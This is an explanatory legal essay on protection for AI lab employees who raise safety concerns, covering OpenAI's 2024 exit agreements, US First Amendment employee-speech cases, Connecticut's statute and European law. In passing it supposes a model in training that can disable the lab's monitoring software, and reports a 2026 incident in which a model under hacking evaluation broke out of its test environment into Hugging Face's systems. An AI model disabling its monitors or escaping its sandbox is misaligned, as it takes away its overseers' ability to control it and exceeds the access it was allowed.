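# Legal protection for AI lab employees who raise safety concerns inside the company, with government or in public

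## Why AI lab employees have little protection by default

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems employ people to find out what those systems can do and how they might cause harm. Sometimes one of these employees concludes that a system is dangerous and that the company is not doing enough about it. United States law has no general rule that protects private-sector workers who raise such concerns. By default it favours the employer, with scattered exceptions that mostly depend on what the worker reported and to whom.

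The default is at-will employment, under which an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason that no law or contract forbids, including a bad reason or something the worker said. According to *Was it something I said?*, a study of workplace speech by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, private non-union jobs start from this rule in every state except Montana. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people lost their jobs for asking whether their workplaces were putting them or the public in danger, which is similar to what a worried AI researcher does.

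A contract can override the at-will default. Union agreements commonly allow dismissal only for "just cause", meaning the employer must show a proper reason, but they cover only about 6% of private-sector workers. AIWI, a group that advises whistleblowers at AI companies, describes at-will disclaimers as standard across the US technology industry.

Nor does the constitutional right to free speech fill the gap. The First Amendment restrains only state action, meaning conduct attributable to government. A public agency that fires an employee for criticising it may have to defend the decision under the First Amendment, though EPI stresses that public employers are often free to punish speech too. A private company that does the same thing has not touched the employee's constitutional rights, however important the subject. ("Private" here means non-governmental, so it includes companies whose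 shares trade on a stock exchange.)

### The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

Contracts can also take away freedom that an employee would otherwise have. A confidentiality agreement bars staff from passing on information they learned at work, such as model designs or test results. A non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even when the criticism reveals nothing confidential. For example, an employee who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can call the company's leaders reckless in a radio interview if she reveals no internal information, but a non-disparagement agreement would prohibit this.

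Until May 2024, OpenAI put both kinds of promise in the papers it gave to departing staff. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), published by Vox on May 17, described an exit agreement that forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed breached it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

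Employees receive equity, a stake in the company, as part of their pay, and it vests once they have worked long enough to earn it. At a start-up such as OpenAI, it can be worth far more than their salary. A California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted and Business Insider quoted called the threat to take back equity "egregious and unusual".

One employee who refused was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. He quit in April 2024, telling his team by email that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. His vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, he told the New York Times in a report carried by the NZ Herald, and made up most of what he owned.

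He had already given a version of this on the forum LessWrong, where a user named simeon_c had suggested that funders compensate him. Kokotajlo wrote that he had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth, leaving 15%. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. One participant assumed he meant unvested equity, because companies usually offer departing employees some extra severance for signing. The comment was later corrected to say that OpenAI's terms were "unusually brutal" and that the threat did cover equity that people had already earned.

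By refusing, Kokotajlo kept the right to state his opinion of OpenAI, though he expected to lose most of his savings as a result. He had no right to publish what he had seen there, because the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined still applied.

OpenAI backed down within a week. After the Vox story appeared, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone didn't sign an agreement. Piper's sources close to the company saw this as a change of policy. On May 18 Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded in a post that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that he had not known about it and should have. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post.

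Vox then published leaked documents that made this harder to accept. As Gizmodo reported, Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity threat. His signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but the clause was plainly not just a junior administrator's work. The documents also showed that OpenAI had pressed people hard to sign, in some cases giving them seven days.

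On May 23, OpenAI told its former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to the memo that CNBC saw and NBC Los Angeles published. On those terms, Kokotajlo would keep his equity after all. OpenAI also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the old ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless the company had also promised not to disparage the employee.

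It is less clear how complete the release was. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it covered "a majority" of past employees. By August, a spokesperson claimed that OpenAI had voided the provisions for all current and former employees. The statement, as reported in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024), did not mention mutual provisions. Either OpenAI had dropped its exception for those over the summer, or the spokesperson was overstating the release. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the period, pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release.

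OpenAI has repeatedly said that it never took anyone's equity. That may well be true, but it is also what we would expect if the threat to do so worked, because the company would have no reason to carry it out against people who signed and kept quiet.

OpenAI backed down because a reporter had the documents and one employee had been willing to lose the money, not because a court or agency forced it to. Afterwards, in July 2024, anonymous employees wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting securities violations, made them waive whistleblower rewards and required them to notify the company if they spoke to regulators, as Nicodemus reported in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights*. No outcome is publicly known, according to AIWI.

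OpenAI's terms have since changed. In its Raising Concerns Policy of January 12, 2026, OpenAI (2026) promises not to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish staff who raise concerns in good faith. The promise covers concerns about AI safety as well as misconduct. Employees may also report to an outside authority without telling the company first, which is the reverse of what the SEC complaint alleged.

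OpenAI's policy lists media leaks among its examples of misconduct. In the announcement that accompanied it, OpenAI (2026) noted that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. An employee who loses her job may also be unable to rely on an internal policy. According to AIWI, such policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them.

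### What a whistleblower statute does

A whistleblower statute creates an exception to at-will employment. It specifies who is protected, what they may report and to whom, and it sets remedies, such as reinstatement or lost wages, for employees who are punished anyway. Gantt, a Harvard Law School student writing on the labour-law site OnLabor, treats the first three as choices that any legislature has to make. An employee who fails to meet any one of these conditions falls back on the default rules of at-will employment, so even a true and serious report can go unprotected if she makes it to the wrong audience.

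AI safety warnings can fall outside the existing whistleblower statutes. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, which would describe many AI safety warnings, but it covers only government employees. Federal law generally protects private-sector workers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and no single statute unites these protections, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, protects some warnings of catastrophic risk, but only from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Gantt cites a critic's complaint that this leaves out contractors, external auditors and staff who work in other parts of the company.

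The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill written for AI workers, would give broader protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending that November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Where no statute applies, a dismissed employee may sue under the public-policy exception, a rule in about 45 states against firing people for reasons that violate the state's declared policy. In Whistleblower Network News' *Open letter from OpenAI employees highlights concerns around oversight and whistleblower protections*, a founding partner of the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto thinks the exception should cover an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophic impact. He may be right, but he represents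 whistleblowers for a living, and EPI finds that judges apply the exception inconsistently. It also helps only after the employee has been fired. Gantt argues that people will speak up if the law assures them that they won't lose their jobs, and a lawsuit they may not win doesn't give them that assurance.

### Why safety warnings fit these laws badly

Much of American whistleblower law followed scandals. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act after the financial crisis of 2008. In such cases, the typical whistleblower has seen the company do something forbidden and can identify the transaction.

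An AI safety warning is usually a prediction. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that he put the chance of advanced AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. He may have good grounds for that estimate, but nobody can check it against records, and waiting to see what happens would make the warning useless. Narrower warnings about what one model might do after release have the same problem, but less severely.

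Warnings of this kind also rest on technical judgments about which competent colleagues disagree, and OpenAI's policy therefore handles safety concerns differently from reports of misconduct. An investigator handles misconduct reports, gathering documents and trying to determine whether someone violated a law or a policy. A safety concern leads to a review of whether the right decision-makers had enough information, which OpenAI states is not a formal investigation. That seems a sensible way to run a research organisation, but it leaves an employee whose concern is rejected with no finding of wrongdoing to show anyone. Whistleblower statutes reduce this difficulty by requiring a reasonable belief. A report meets that standard if a person with the employee's knowledge could have believed it true, even if it later proves wrong. But it is hard to say what a reasonable person would believe about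 a model's future behaviour when specialists disagree.

The conduct that employees report is also often lawful. For example, Kokotajlo said he had learned that in 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, began testing a version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the "deployment safety board" that the two companies had set up to review new models. Some OpenAI staff believed that this version contained GPT-4, then unreleased. A Microsoft spokesperson disputed the account and denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. Even if Kokotajlo was right on every point, the tests breached a review procedure that the two companies had agreed between themselves, and may not have broken any law. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised Kokotajlo and the other signatories of a June 2024 open letter on the right to warn, told the same newspaper that traditional whistleblower protection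 typically applies to reports of illegal activity.

### A researcher and a training run

A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. A safety researcher works at a private AI lab in California. While testing a model that is still in training, she finds that it can disable the software the lab uses to monitor it. She reports this in a memo, as her job requires, and recommends stopping the training run. Her managers read the memo, disagree with her about how serious the finding is, and continue the run. The model has not harmed anyone so far, and she knows of no law that the lab has broken. She signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined.

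In 2026, while OpenAI was evaluating a model's hacking skills, the model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical employee who had foreseen this and told a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected her.

The researcher in the example could tell her manager or the company's board, which are internal channels, meaning routes for raising a concern within the company. She could also tell the state attorney general or Congress, which are regulatory channels, meaning routes to a public authority. She could talk to colleagues who share her worry, and perhaps act together with them. She could call a journalist, which is public disclosure, meaning telling the press, the public or anyone else who is neither the employer nor a public authority.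 Or she could go to a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that the lab allows to test its models or examine its safety practices. The evaluator is hard to classify because it is neither her employer nor a public authority, but the lab gave it access.

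## How the First Amendment treats a public employee's criticism, audience by audience

If the researcher worked for a government lab, she could invoke the First Amendment against her employer. Her chances of winning would depend partly on whom she told, and more on whether telling them was part of her job. The Supreme Court developed these rules, which do not bind private labs, in cases about teachers and prosecutors.

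For much of the twentieth century, public employees had roughly as little protection for their speech as private employees have now. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, wrote in 1892 that a policeman may have a right to talk politics but has no right to be a policeman. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in Connick v. Myers (1983), this view gave way in the 1950s and 1960s, when the Court struck down several state requirements that teachers and other public employees swear loyalty oaths or reveal which groups they belonged to.

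A court now works through five questions:

1. Did the employee speak as a citizen, or as part of the job?
2. Was the subject a matter of public concern, meaning a subject of political, social or other concern to the community?
3. Does the employer's interest in running its service outweigh the interest in the speech?
4. Did the speech help to cause the punishment?
5. Would the employer have done the same thing anyway?

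One unfavourable answer usually defeats the claim. The employee must prove that her speech helped cause the punishment, and the employer must prove that it would have punished her anyway. The Court added these questions over several decades, in a different order from the one given here.

### Criticism in the media

The balancing test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). Marvin Pickering, a public high school teacher in Illinois, wrote to a local newspaper in 1964 after voters had rejected a tax increase for the schools. His letter attacked how the school board raised and spent money, including how much went to athletics, and accused the superintendent of trying to stop teachers from criticising an earlier proposal. The board fired him, and the Illinois courts upheld the dismissal, reasoning that he had accepted a duty not to make such statements about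 the schools when he took the job.

The Supreme Court reversed. It weighed the teacher's interest, as a citizen, in commenting on matters of public concern against the state's interest, as an employer, in the efficiency of its services. The Court reasoned that school funding was a question for the voters, and that teachers were the most likely to have informed opinions about it. Pickering did not work closely with the people he criticised, so his letter did not threaten discipline or harmony at work. The board had no evidence that the letter had harmed the schools, and as far as the Court could tell, everyone but the board had greeted it with "massive apathy and total disbelief".

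The U.S. Supreme Court protected even Pickering's false statements, because nobody had proved that he knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were true. But the figures he got wrong were on the public record, and the board could easily have published the right ones. The Court left open what would happen if an employee made careless claims about the daily running of a service, where the public would assume she knew the facts and the employer would struggle to correct her. It suggested that some jobs might need so much confidentiality that an employer could dismiss someone even for accurate public statements. It also did not decide whether an employer could require staff to complain to their superiors before going to the public.

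So the case does not protect everything a public employee tells journalists. A government scientist who revealed test results from an unreleased system would be using the kind of inside knowledge that Pickering did not have.

She would also have to show why she lost her job. In 1971 the Mt. Healthy school board in Ohio decided not to renew the contract of a teacher, Fred Doyle. Doyle had phoned a radio station and described his principal's memo on how teachers should dress, which the station reported as news. He had also argued with cafeteria staff, called students "sons of bitches" and made an obscene gesture to two girls. When he asked for reasons, the board cited both the radio call and the gesture.

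The trial court ordered the board to rehire Doyle because the call was protected speech and had played a substantial part in the board's decision to let him go. In Mt. Healthy v. Doyle (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously found this too generous, because an employee with a poor record, whom the board would have let go anyway, could save his job by phoning a radio station. Under the Court's test, the employee must show that protected speech was a "motivating factor" in the decision. The employer can still win by showing that it would, more likely than not, have made the same decision without the speech. The case went back to the lower courts, where Doyle eventually lost.

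One part of the ruling helps public employees who have no other job security. Doyle had no tenure, and the board could have let him go for no reason at all, but the Court held that he could still sue if the board had let him go for exercising his First Amendment rights.

### Complaints to superiors and colleagues

Pickering and Doyle had both gone to the media, but Bessie Givhan, also a teacher, took her complaints to her principal in private. She objected to school district policies and practices that she considered racially discriminatory, and the principal described her manner as "insulting", "hostile", "loud" and "arrogant". After the district dismissed her, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not cover criticism she had expressed only in private.

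In *Givhan v. Western Line Consolidated School District* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a public employee does not give up constitutional protection by speaking to her employer instead of the public. The principal could not claim to be an unwilling listener, because he had opened his office door to Givhan. But the district could still try to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway, because the Court had not decided *Mt. Healthy*, which allows that defense, until after her trial.

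Sheila Myers raised her concerns with her colleagues and lost her First Amendment case. She was an assistant prosecutor in New Orleans. In October 1980 the district attorney, Harry Connick, decided to transfer her to another section of the criminal court, and she objected. When a supervisor suggested that others in the office did not share her concerns, she wrote a questionnaire overnight and gave it to 15 of them. She asked about transfers and morale, whether they trusted five named supervisors, whether the office needed a grievance committee, and whether they felt pressure to work in political campaigns. The supervisor phoned Connick to report a "mini-insurrection", and Connick fired her.

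The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by five votes to four. A court looks at the content, form and context of speech to decide whether it addresses a matter of public concern. The majority regarded most of the questionnaire as an extension of Myers's dispute about her own transfer. Only the question about political campaigns addressed a matter of public concern, because pressure to work for a candidate can violate an employee's constitutional rights. Myers therefore had only a weak interest to weigh against Connick's. The majority deferred to his view that she had undermined his authority, and it did not require him to wait for actual harm to the office. But it warned that an employer might need a stronger case for punishing speech that dealt more substantially with matters of public concern.

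Justice Brennan, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the majority had used context twice, first to find that most of the questions were not of public concern and then to find that they were disruptive. In his view, where and why someone makes a statement does not affect whether its subject matters to the public. His logic seems right, since low morale in a prosecutor's office may interest voters however they learn of it. But courts follow the majority's approach, and according to EPI, the First Amendment rarely protects what public employees say about their working conditions.

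A safety warning should have a stronger claim to protection than Myers's questionnaire. The majority pointed out that Myers had not tried to expose "actual or potential wrongdoing" by Connick or anyone else. A researcher's warning that a model can disable its monitoring software is not a complaint about her own treatment. Her claim would be weaker if she first raised the problem during an argument about her promotion, because her employer could then present it as part of a personal dispute.

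### Speech that is part of the job

Unlike Givhan and Myers, Richard Ceballos was doing his assigned work when he upset his employer. He was a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles County, and in February 2000 a defence lawyer asked him to review a case in which the police had used an allegedly inaccurate affidavit, or sworn statement, to obtain a search warrant. Ceballos visited the place it described and concluded that the affidavit contained serious misrepresentations. For example, it mentioned tyre tracks on a road whose surface, he thought, would hardly have shown any.

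Ceballos told his supervisors and wrote a memo recommending that they drop the case. After a heated meeting with the sheriff's department, the supervisors went ahead with the prosecution. He claimed that they then retaliated for the memo by reassigning him, transferring him to another courthouse and denying him a promotion. They denied retaliating and gave other explanations, such as staffing needs. His position resembled that of the safety researcher whose managers rejected her memo.

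The U.S. Supreme Court's *Garcetti et al. v. Ceballos* (2006) decided the case against Ceballos, again by five votes to four. The majority held that public employees do not speak as citizens when carrying out their duties, so the First Amendment does not stop their employers from disciplining them for what they say then. Courts apply this rule on duty speech (statements an employee makes as part of the job) before they consider public concern or do any balancing, so it made no difference that the memo alleged government misconduct or that Ceballos might have been right.

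The majority compared each employee with an ordinary citizen to explain why Pickering's letter to the newspaper was protected and Ceballos's memo to his supervisors was not. The school board had punished Pickering for writing to the paper about school spending, which any resident of Will County was free to do. Private citizens do not write memos advising a district attorney's office how to handle its cases. Ceballos wrote his only because the county paid him to, and the majority concluded that the county could control such work without taking away any freedom he had as a citizen.

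The majority also gave practical reasons. Official communications have official consequences, so supervisors need to make sure they are accurate and show good judgment. If every memo could give rise to a constitutional claim, judges would have to oversee routine exchanges between public employees and their managers. The majority added that employees could still take part in public debate, and that whistleblower statutes and other laws already protected people who expose wrongdoing.

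These are good reasons to let a manager correct a badly argued memo, but they are less convincing when the memo is accurate and unwelcome. Justice Stevens raised this objection in dissent and cited several earlier cases, including one about an engineer who lost his job after telling his supervisors that a dam might be structurally unstable.

Duty speech is not always easy to distinguish from other speech. Ceballos had conceded that the memo was part of his job, so the U.S. Supreme Court did not need to define an employee's duties in detail. It said only that the inquiry is practical and that employers cannot remove rights by writing excessively broad job descriptions. Justice Souter, also dissenting, expected employers to try this and lawsuits to follow over which of the listed duties were real. He asked whether a government nuclear scientist who complains to a supervisor about a colleague's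 careless handling of radioactive material is speaking as part of the job, and the majority's opinion gives no clear answer.

Ceballos had also testified at a hearing about the warrant, and Souter thought that any claim of retaliation for truthful testimony needed separate analysis. FIRE's *Pickering v. Board of Education*, a case summary by a free-speech organisation, describes the question in Lane v. Franks (2014) as whether the First Amendment protects a public employee's testimony under subpoena when testifying is not among his ordinary responsibilities. The Court held that it does. The ruling leaves open whether the same protection covers someone who testifies as a regular part of the job, such as a forensic analyst.

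### What changes with the audience

The leading cases produced these results:

| Audience | What the employee said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A superior, as part of the job | Ceballos's memo about a search warrant | No First Amendment protection |
| A superior, outside assigned duties | Givhan's complaints about discrimination | Protection applies, but the employer may show that it would have dismissed her anyway |
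| Colleagues | Myers's questionnaire | The Court upheld the dismissal, treating most of it as a personal grievance |
| A court, outside ordinary duties | Testimony under subpoena in Lane | Protection applies |
| The press | Pickering's letter about school funding | The Court found the dismissal unconstitutional |

None of these employees had gone to a regulator. The nearest example the U.S. Supreme Court discussed is a Texas state college teacher who testified before committees of the state legislature. Connick lists his case among those that protect speech on matters of public concern. But the duty-speech rule does not depend on who receives the statement. If an employee's job requires her to report something to an outside authority, that report may well count as duty speech too. Souter gave the example of a building inspector who has to report an attempted bribe. He read the majority's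 rule as denying that inspector First Amendment protection.

If the safety researcher works at a government lab, her memo has no constitutional protection, because writing it was her job. An engineer from another team who raised the same finding with the same manager would resemble Givhan, and a court could then weigh his interest against the lab's. So the person who ran the tests and understands them best has the weaker claim. Souter thought this was backwards, arguing that speech may be more valuable to the public when it comes from someone whose duties have given her close knowledge of the subject.

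If she went to a journalist instead, she would probably be speaking as a citizen, unless talking to the press was one of her duties. The danger of a powerful AI system is very likely a matter of public concern. The difficult question would be whether her interest in speaking outweighed the lab's interests as her employer, and the lab would argue that her work was confidential.

### The incentive to go public first

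Stevens called it "perverse" to give employees a reason to voice their concerns in public before talking frankly to their superiors. The federal appeals court that had ruled in Ceballos's favour similarly thought it inconsistent to make public employers tolerate some criticism in public while letting them punish what employees said in the course of their duties. Souter added that an employee who repeated an unprotected memo's contents in a letter to a newspaper would apparently regain some protection.

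The U.S. Supreme Court majority replied that the inconsistency was limited, because it affected only speech made as part of an employee's job duties and not private complaints like Givhan's. It also thought that employers who want to hear concerns privately could solve the problem themselves by setting up internal procedures that welcome criticism. Employees with such a forum would be less likely to decide that speaking publicly is the safest course.

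This works for an employer that wants to hear bad news, but one that would rather suppress it has no reason to set up the procedure. If the employer did set one up, then ignored its own rules and punished the employee for the memo, she would have no constitutional claim. The majority relied on employers' self-interest, which gives them the least reason to listen when acting on the warning would be expensive.

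Stevens's objection also needs some qualification. Going public gives an employee only a chance of protection, since she still has to win the balancing test. And a researcher whose job is to write safety memos cannot skip the memo and call a reporter instead, because her employer would have good reason to dismiss her for not writing it. She will usually write it first, and the First Amendment does not protect her if her employer punishes her for it.

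The rule on causation could make this worse. Suppose she writes the memo, her managers reject it, and she then speaks to a journalist. Her employer fires her, and a court decides that the interview was protected speech. Under Mt. Healthy, the employer can still win by proving that it would have fired her anyway, and it might argue that it would have done so because of the memo. If the court believed this, she would seem to lose her constitutional claim, because the First Amendment does not forbid punishing public employees for what they say as part of their job duties. But the employer would have to admit that it punishes staff for safety warnings, which might breach a whistleblower statute and would certainly look bad.

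The dissenters proposed ways to protect some duty speech without letting employees sue over every memo. Souter would have let courts balance the interests when an employee spoke responsibly about a matter of unusual importance, such as official dishonesty, other serious wrongdoing or a threat to health and safety. The majority feared too many lawsuits, but the appeals court covering California had protected speech of this kind for more than 17 years. Ceballos's lawyer counted only about 70 such cases a year in the federal appeals courts and 100 in the district courts nationwide.

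Justice Breyer dissented separately because he thought Souter's test was too broad. Police officers, firefighters, building inspectors and hospital workers deal with health and safety every day, so a test that covers those subjects would exclude few claims. He would have allowed balancing where the employee had both a professional and a constitutional obligation to speak. Ceballos qualified because lawyers' professional rules can require them to speak and the Constitution requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that helps the defence. A prison doctor who reports dangerous conditions in the cells might also qualify. An AI safety researcher would probably pass Souter's test if her memo was careful, but would struggle to pass Breyer's because she has no comparable constitutional duty to report her findings.

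### Federal civil servants and the 2026 duty-speech bill

Public employees may have rights under statutes as well as the Constitution. The Garcetti majority described whistleblower laws as a "powerful network", but Souter thought they were a patchwork. Some state laws covered everyone who worked for a public body, while others covered only employees of the state itself. He listed seven states whose laws protected only employees who told their bosses first, and five whose laws barred employers from requiring this. Two people who did the same job and gave the same warning in the same way could therefore have different rights.

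In Garcetti, the U.S. Supreme Court majority told employees like Ceballos to rely on statutes. But the main federal statute, the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal civil servants, then had much the same gap as the Constitution. Souter noted that courts had refused to apply it to disclosures employees made to their immediate supervisors or to statements they made as part of their normal duties.

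Congress has since amended the Act to deal with duty speech, but employees whose main job is to investigate and report wrongdoing still have more difficulty proving retaliation. According to Government Executive (2026), the courts and the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, have held them to a higher standard than other civil servants. An auditor who reports fraud may therefore have a harder case than a clerk who comes across the same fraud by accident.

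Tom Devine, legal director of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower advocacy group, thinks the problem is wider. He told the same outlet that a recent Board decision had cancelled normal whistleblower rights for everyone whose job description allows them to act on problems they discover. He was campaigning for a change in the law, and other lawyers may read the decision more narrowly. If he is right, the decision would affect a large part of the civil service, including many scientists and safety inspectors.

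*S. 4100* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Chuck Grassley and Ron Wyden introduced on March 16, would remove the separate rule for investigators. The Act lists circumstances that do not disqualify a disclosure from protection. The bill would extend that list to disclosures that an employee makes in the normal course of her duties, if her principal job function is "to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing". The change is meant to require auditors and investigators to prove only what other federal whistleblowers must prove.

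The bill would not change the constitutional rule, so it would not help a state prosecutor in Ceballos's position. Even within the federal government, the new wording covers only people whose job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. A scientist at a federal lab who mostly designs tests, and who reports a danger that one of them reveals, might not fit that description. If not, she would have to rely on the Act's general protection. As of June 2026, Congress Docket's *S. 4100* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, showed no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs.

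## Whether public-employee speech rules can be carried over to private AI labs

The First Amendment does not bind a private lab, but a legislature could give lab employees the speech rights that public employees have. Connecticut has done this for private-sector workers in general. The European Court of Human Rights has similarly required governments to protect the speech of employees at private companies.

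The best argument for applying public-employee speech rules to private AI labs comes from *Pickering*, in which the Supreme Court valued the teacher's letter as an informed opinion on a question for the community. AI labs decide whether to release systems that can break into other companies' computers, which matters to the community at least as much as a school's athletics budget. Outsiders also know less about labs than about schools, because they cannot look up a lab's unpublished test results the way residents of Pickering's district could look up the figures he got wrong.

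Under a balancing test, a court could consider how much confidential information an employee revealed, how careful she was and how badly she disrupted the lab's work. An employee who told a reporter that the lab had skipped a safety test might win, but one who published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would lose. Because the test covers any matter of public concern, legislators would not have to list in advance the dangers that employees may report, which is useful in a field that changes quickly.

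The comparison with schools is imperfect because voters had to approve the school tax that Pickering wrote about, while nobody outside a lab votes on its training runs. But voters elect the legislators who decide how to regulate labs, and those legislators depend on information that the labs control.

### Connecticut's statute

Section 31-51q of Connecticut's General Statutes, enacted in 1983, makes any employer liable for disciplining or dismissing someone for exercising free-speech rights under the First Amendment or the state constitution. The employee can recover damages, including punitive damages, and legal fees. In 1999 the state's Supreme Court held that the law protects private employees, rejecting a literal reading that might have given them nothing because a private employer cannot violate the First Amendment. Connecticut courts now ask, roughly, whether the constitution would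 have protected the employee if she had worked for a public agency.

Connecticut's free speech statute does not list the audiences an employee may address, so in principle employees could rely on it after writing to a manager, a regulator or a newspaper. Anderson (2025), in *First Amendment Protection Under Connecticut's Free Speech Statute*, describes the state's approach as unique but also finds a large gap in it.

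Most courts read the word "discipline" in Connecticut's statute narrowly, so an employer can withdraw a promised promotion or bonus without breaking the law. This would matter at an AI lab, where bonuses and new equity grants can make up much of an employee's pay. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 22-24* (2022) extended the statute to threats of discipline but did not define the term.

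Connecticut's protection also ends if the speech substantially or materially interferes with the employee's job performance or her working relationship with the employer. According to *There Are Limits to Connecticut's Employee Free Speech Law*, an article by the law firm Pullman & Comley, the employee has to prove that her speech did not interfere. If the employer claims it dismissed her for poor performance, she also has to show that this was a pretext. Public employees are better off on this point, because *Mt. Healthy* puts the burden of proof on the employer. An employee who sues in Connecticut without substantial justification may have to pay the employer's legal fees.

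### Duty speech in *Schumann* and *Trusz*

Connecticut's Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the statute does not protect speech that is part of a private employee's job when the claim rests on the First Amendment, but in 2015 it ruled that the statute does protect such speech when the claim rests on the state constitution.

Berry Schumann was a senior pathologist at Dianon Systems, a company that tests tissue and fluid samples for doctors. In January 2005 his supervisor, James Amberson, presented a new urine test for detecting cancer, along with new terms for reporting the results. Schumann told Amberson that no clinical research supported the test and that Dianon had not shown it could perform it accurately in its own laboratory. He also warned that the new terms could confuse doctors and harm patients. Dianon launched the test anyway, and Schumann refused to use the terms. The company took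 him off urine testing and fired him in April, citing his refusal and an unexcused absence. A jury sided with him, and the trial court awarded him about $10.1 million.

The state's Supreme Court reversed this judgment in *G. Berry Schumann v. Dianon Systems, Inc* (Norcott, 2012). Schumann had argued that he was paid to approve test results, not to make statements about patient safety. Justice Norcott, writing for the majority, answered that the warnings were duty speech because they arose from Schumann's concern about doing his own job properly. He also thought it would be incongruous to give private employees greater speech rights at work than public employees, so he applied the *Garcetti* rule.

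Norcott added that Schumann would have lost even under the older balancing test. He had stopped doing nearly half his job by refusing to use the new terms. The court also faulted him for sharing his concerns with more junior staff and straining his relationship with Amberson, who was responsible for the terms.

Schumann's refusal to work is a strong reason for ruling against him. The strained relationship is a weak one, because any serious warning about a product is likely to annoy the person in charge of it. If courts count that annoyance as disruption, they will mostly protect warnings that nobody minds. The jury had found that Schumann's speech did not substantially interfere with his work or his working relationship with Dianon, but the court treated constitutional protection as a question of law and reached its own conclusion.

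Richard Trusz ran the unit that valued properties for investment funds at UBS Realty, a subsidiary of the bank UBS. In 2008 he told management that some valuations were wrong, and that the company had to tell investors and return any excess fees. A compliance officer and an outside auditor confirmed that there were errors but did not think them serious enough to require restated figures. Trusz kept objecting, and the company dismissed him in August. A safety researcher is in much the same position if her managers accept her test results but disagree with her about how serious they are.

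In *Richard Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors, LLC, et al* (2015), the Connecticut Supreme Court's majority held that *Garcetti* does not apply under the state constitution, which lets citizens speak freely "on all subjects". Trusz relied on that constitution because *Schumann* had ruled out a First Amendment claim. The majority adopted the test from Justice Souter's *Garcetti* dissent, so what employees of a private company say as part of their jobs can be protected only if it concerns dishonesty, other serious wrongdoing or a threat to health and safety, and not if it is an ordinary disagreement about policy.

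UBS Realty argued that the public has less interest in what happens inside private businesses. The Connecticut Supreme Court agreed that this is generally true, but pointed out that its test covers only practices of significant public concern. The company also claimed that *Garcetti* gave employers a clearer rule. The court doubted this, because judges had struggled to decide what counts as part of someone's job. In one federal case, a teacher filed a grievance over a supervisor's failure to discipline a student who had repeatedly thrown books at the teacher, and the court treated the grievance as speech made as part of his job even though nothing in his job description required it.

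The court also rejected the U.S. Supreme Court's suggestion that employers could solve the problem with internal procedures, because it saw no reason to let each employer decide whether employees should have this protection.

The court did not decide whether Trusz qualified. A business association had argued that he did not, because he kept objecting after two investigations rejected his view. A lab could make the same argument about a researcher who keeps writing memos. In a concurrence in *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors, LLC*, Zarella (2015) agreed with the result but would have held that the statute covers no speech in a private workplace.

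*Trusz* did not overrule *Schumann*, so a claim based only on the First Amendment will fail if a Connecticut employee reported the danger as part of her job. She would need to rely on the state constitution.

### Private employers under the European Convention

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression. Governments may restrict it only by law, and only where necessary for purposes such as protecting confidential information or other people's rights. The European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must also protect this freedom between private parties. If a private company dismisses an employee for speaking out, she first sues in her national courts. If those courts fail to protect her speech adequately, she can take the state, but not the company, to the European Court.

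The court's test for whistleblowers comes from *Guja v. Moldova* (2008). Iacob Guja, a press officer in the public prosecutor's office, lost his job after giving a newspaper letters that suggested political interference in a criminal case. The court considered six criteria:

1. Did the employee have another effective way to report the problem?
2. How strong was the public interest in the information?
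3. Was the information authentic?
4. How much harm did the disclosure do to the employer?
5. Did the employee act in good faith?
6. How severe was the punishment?

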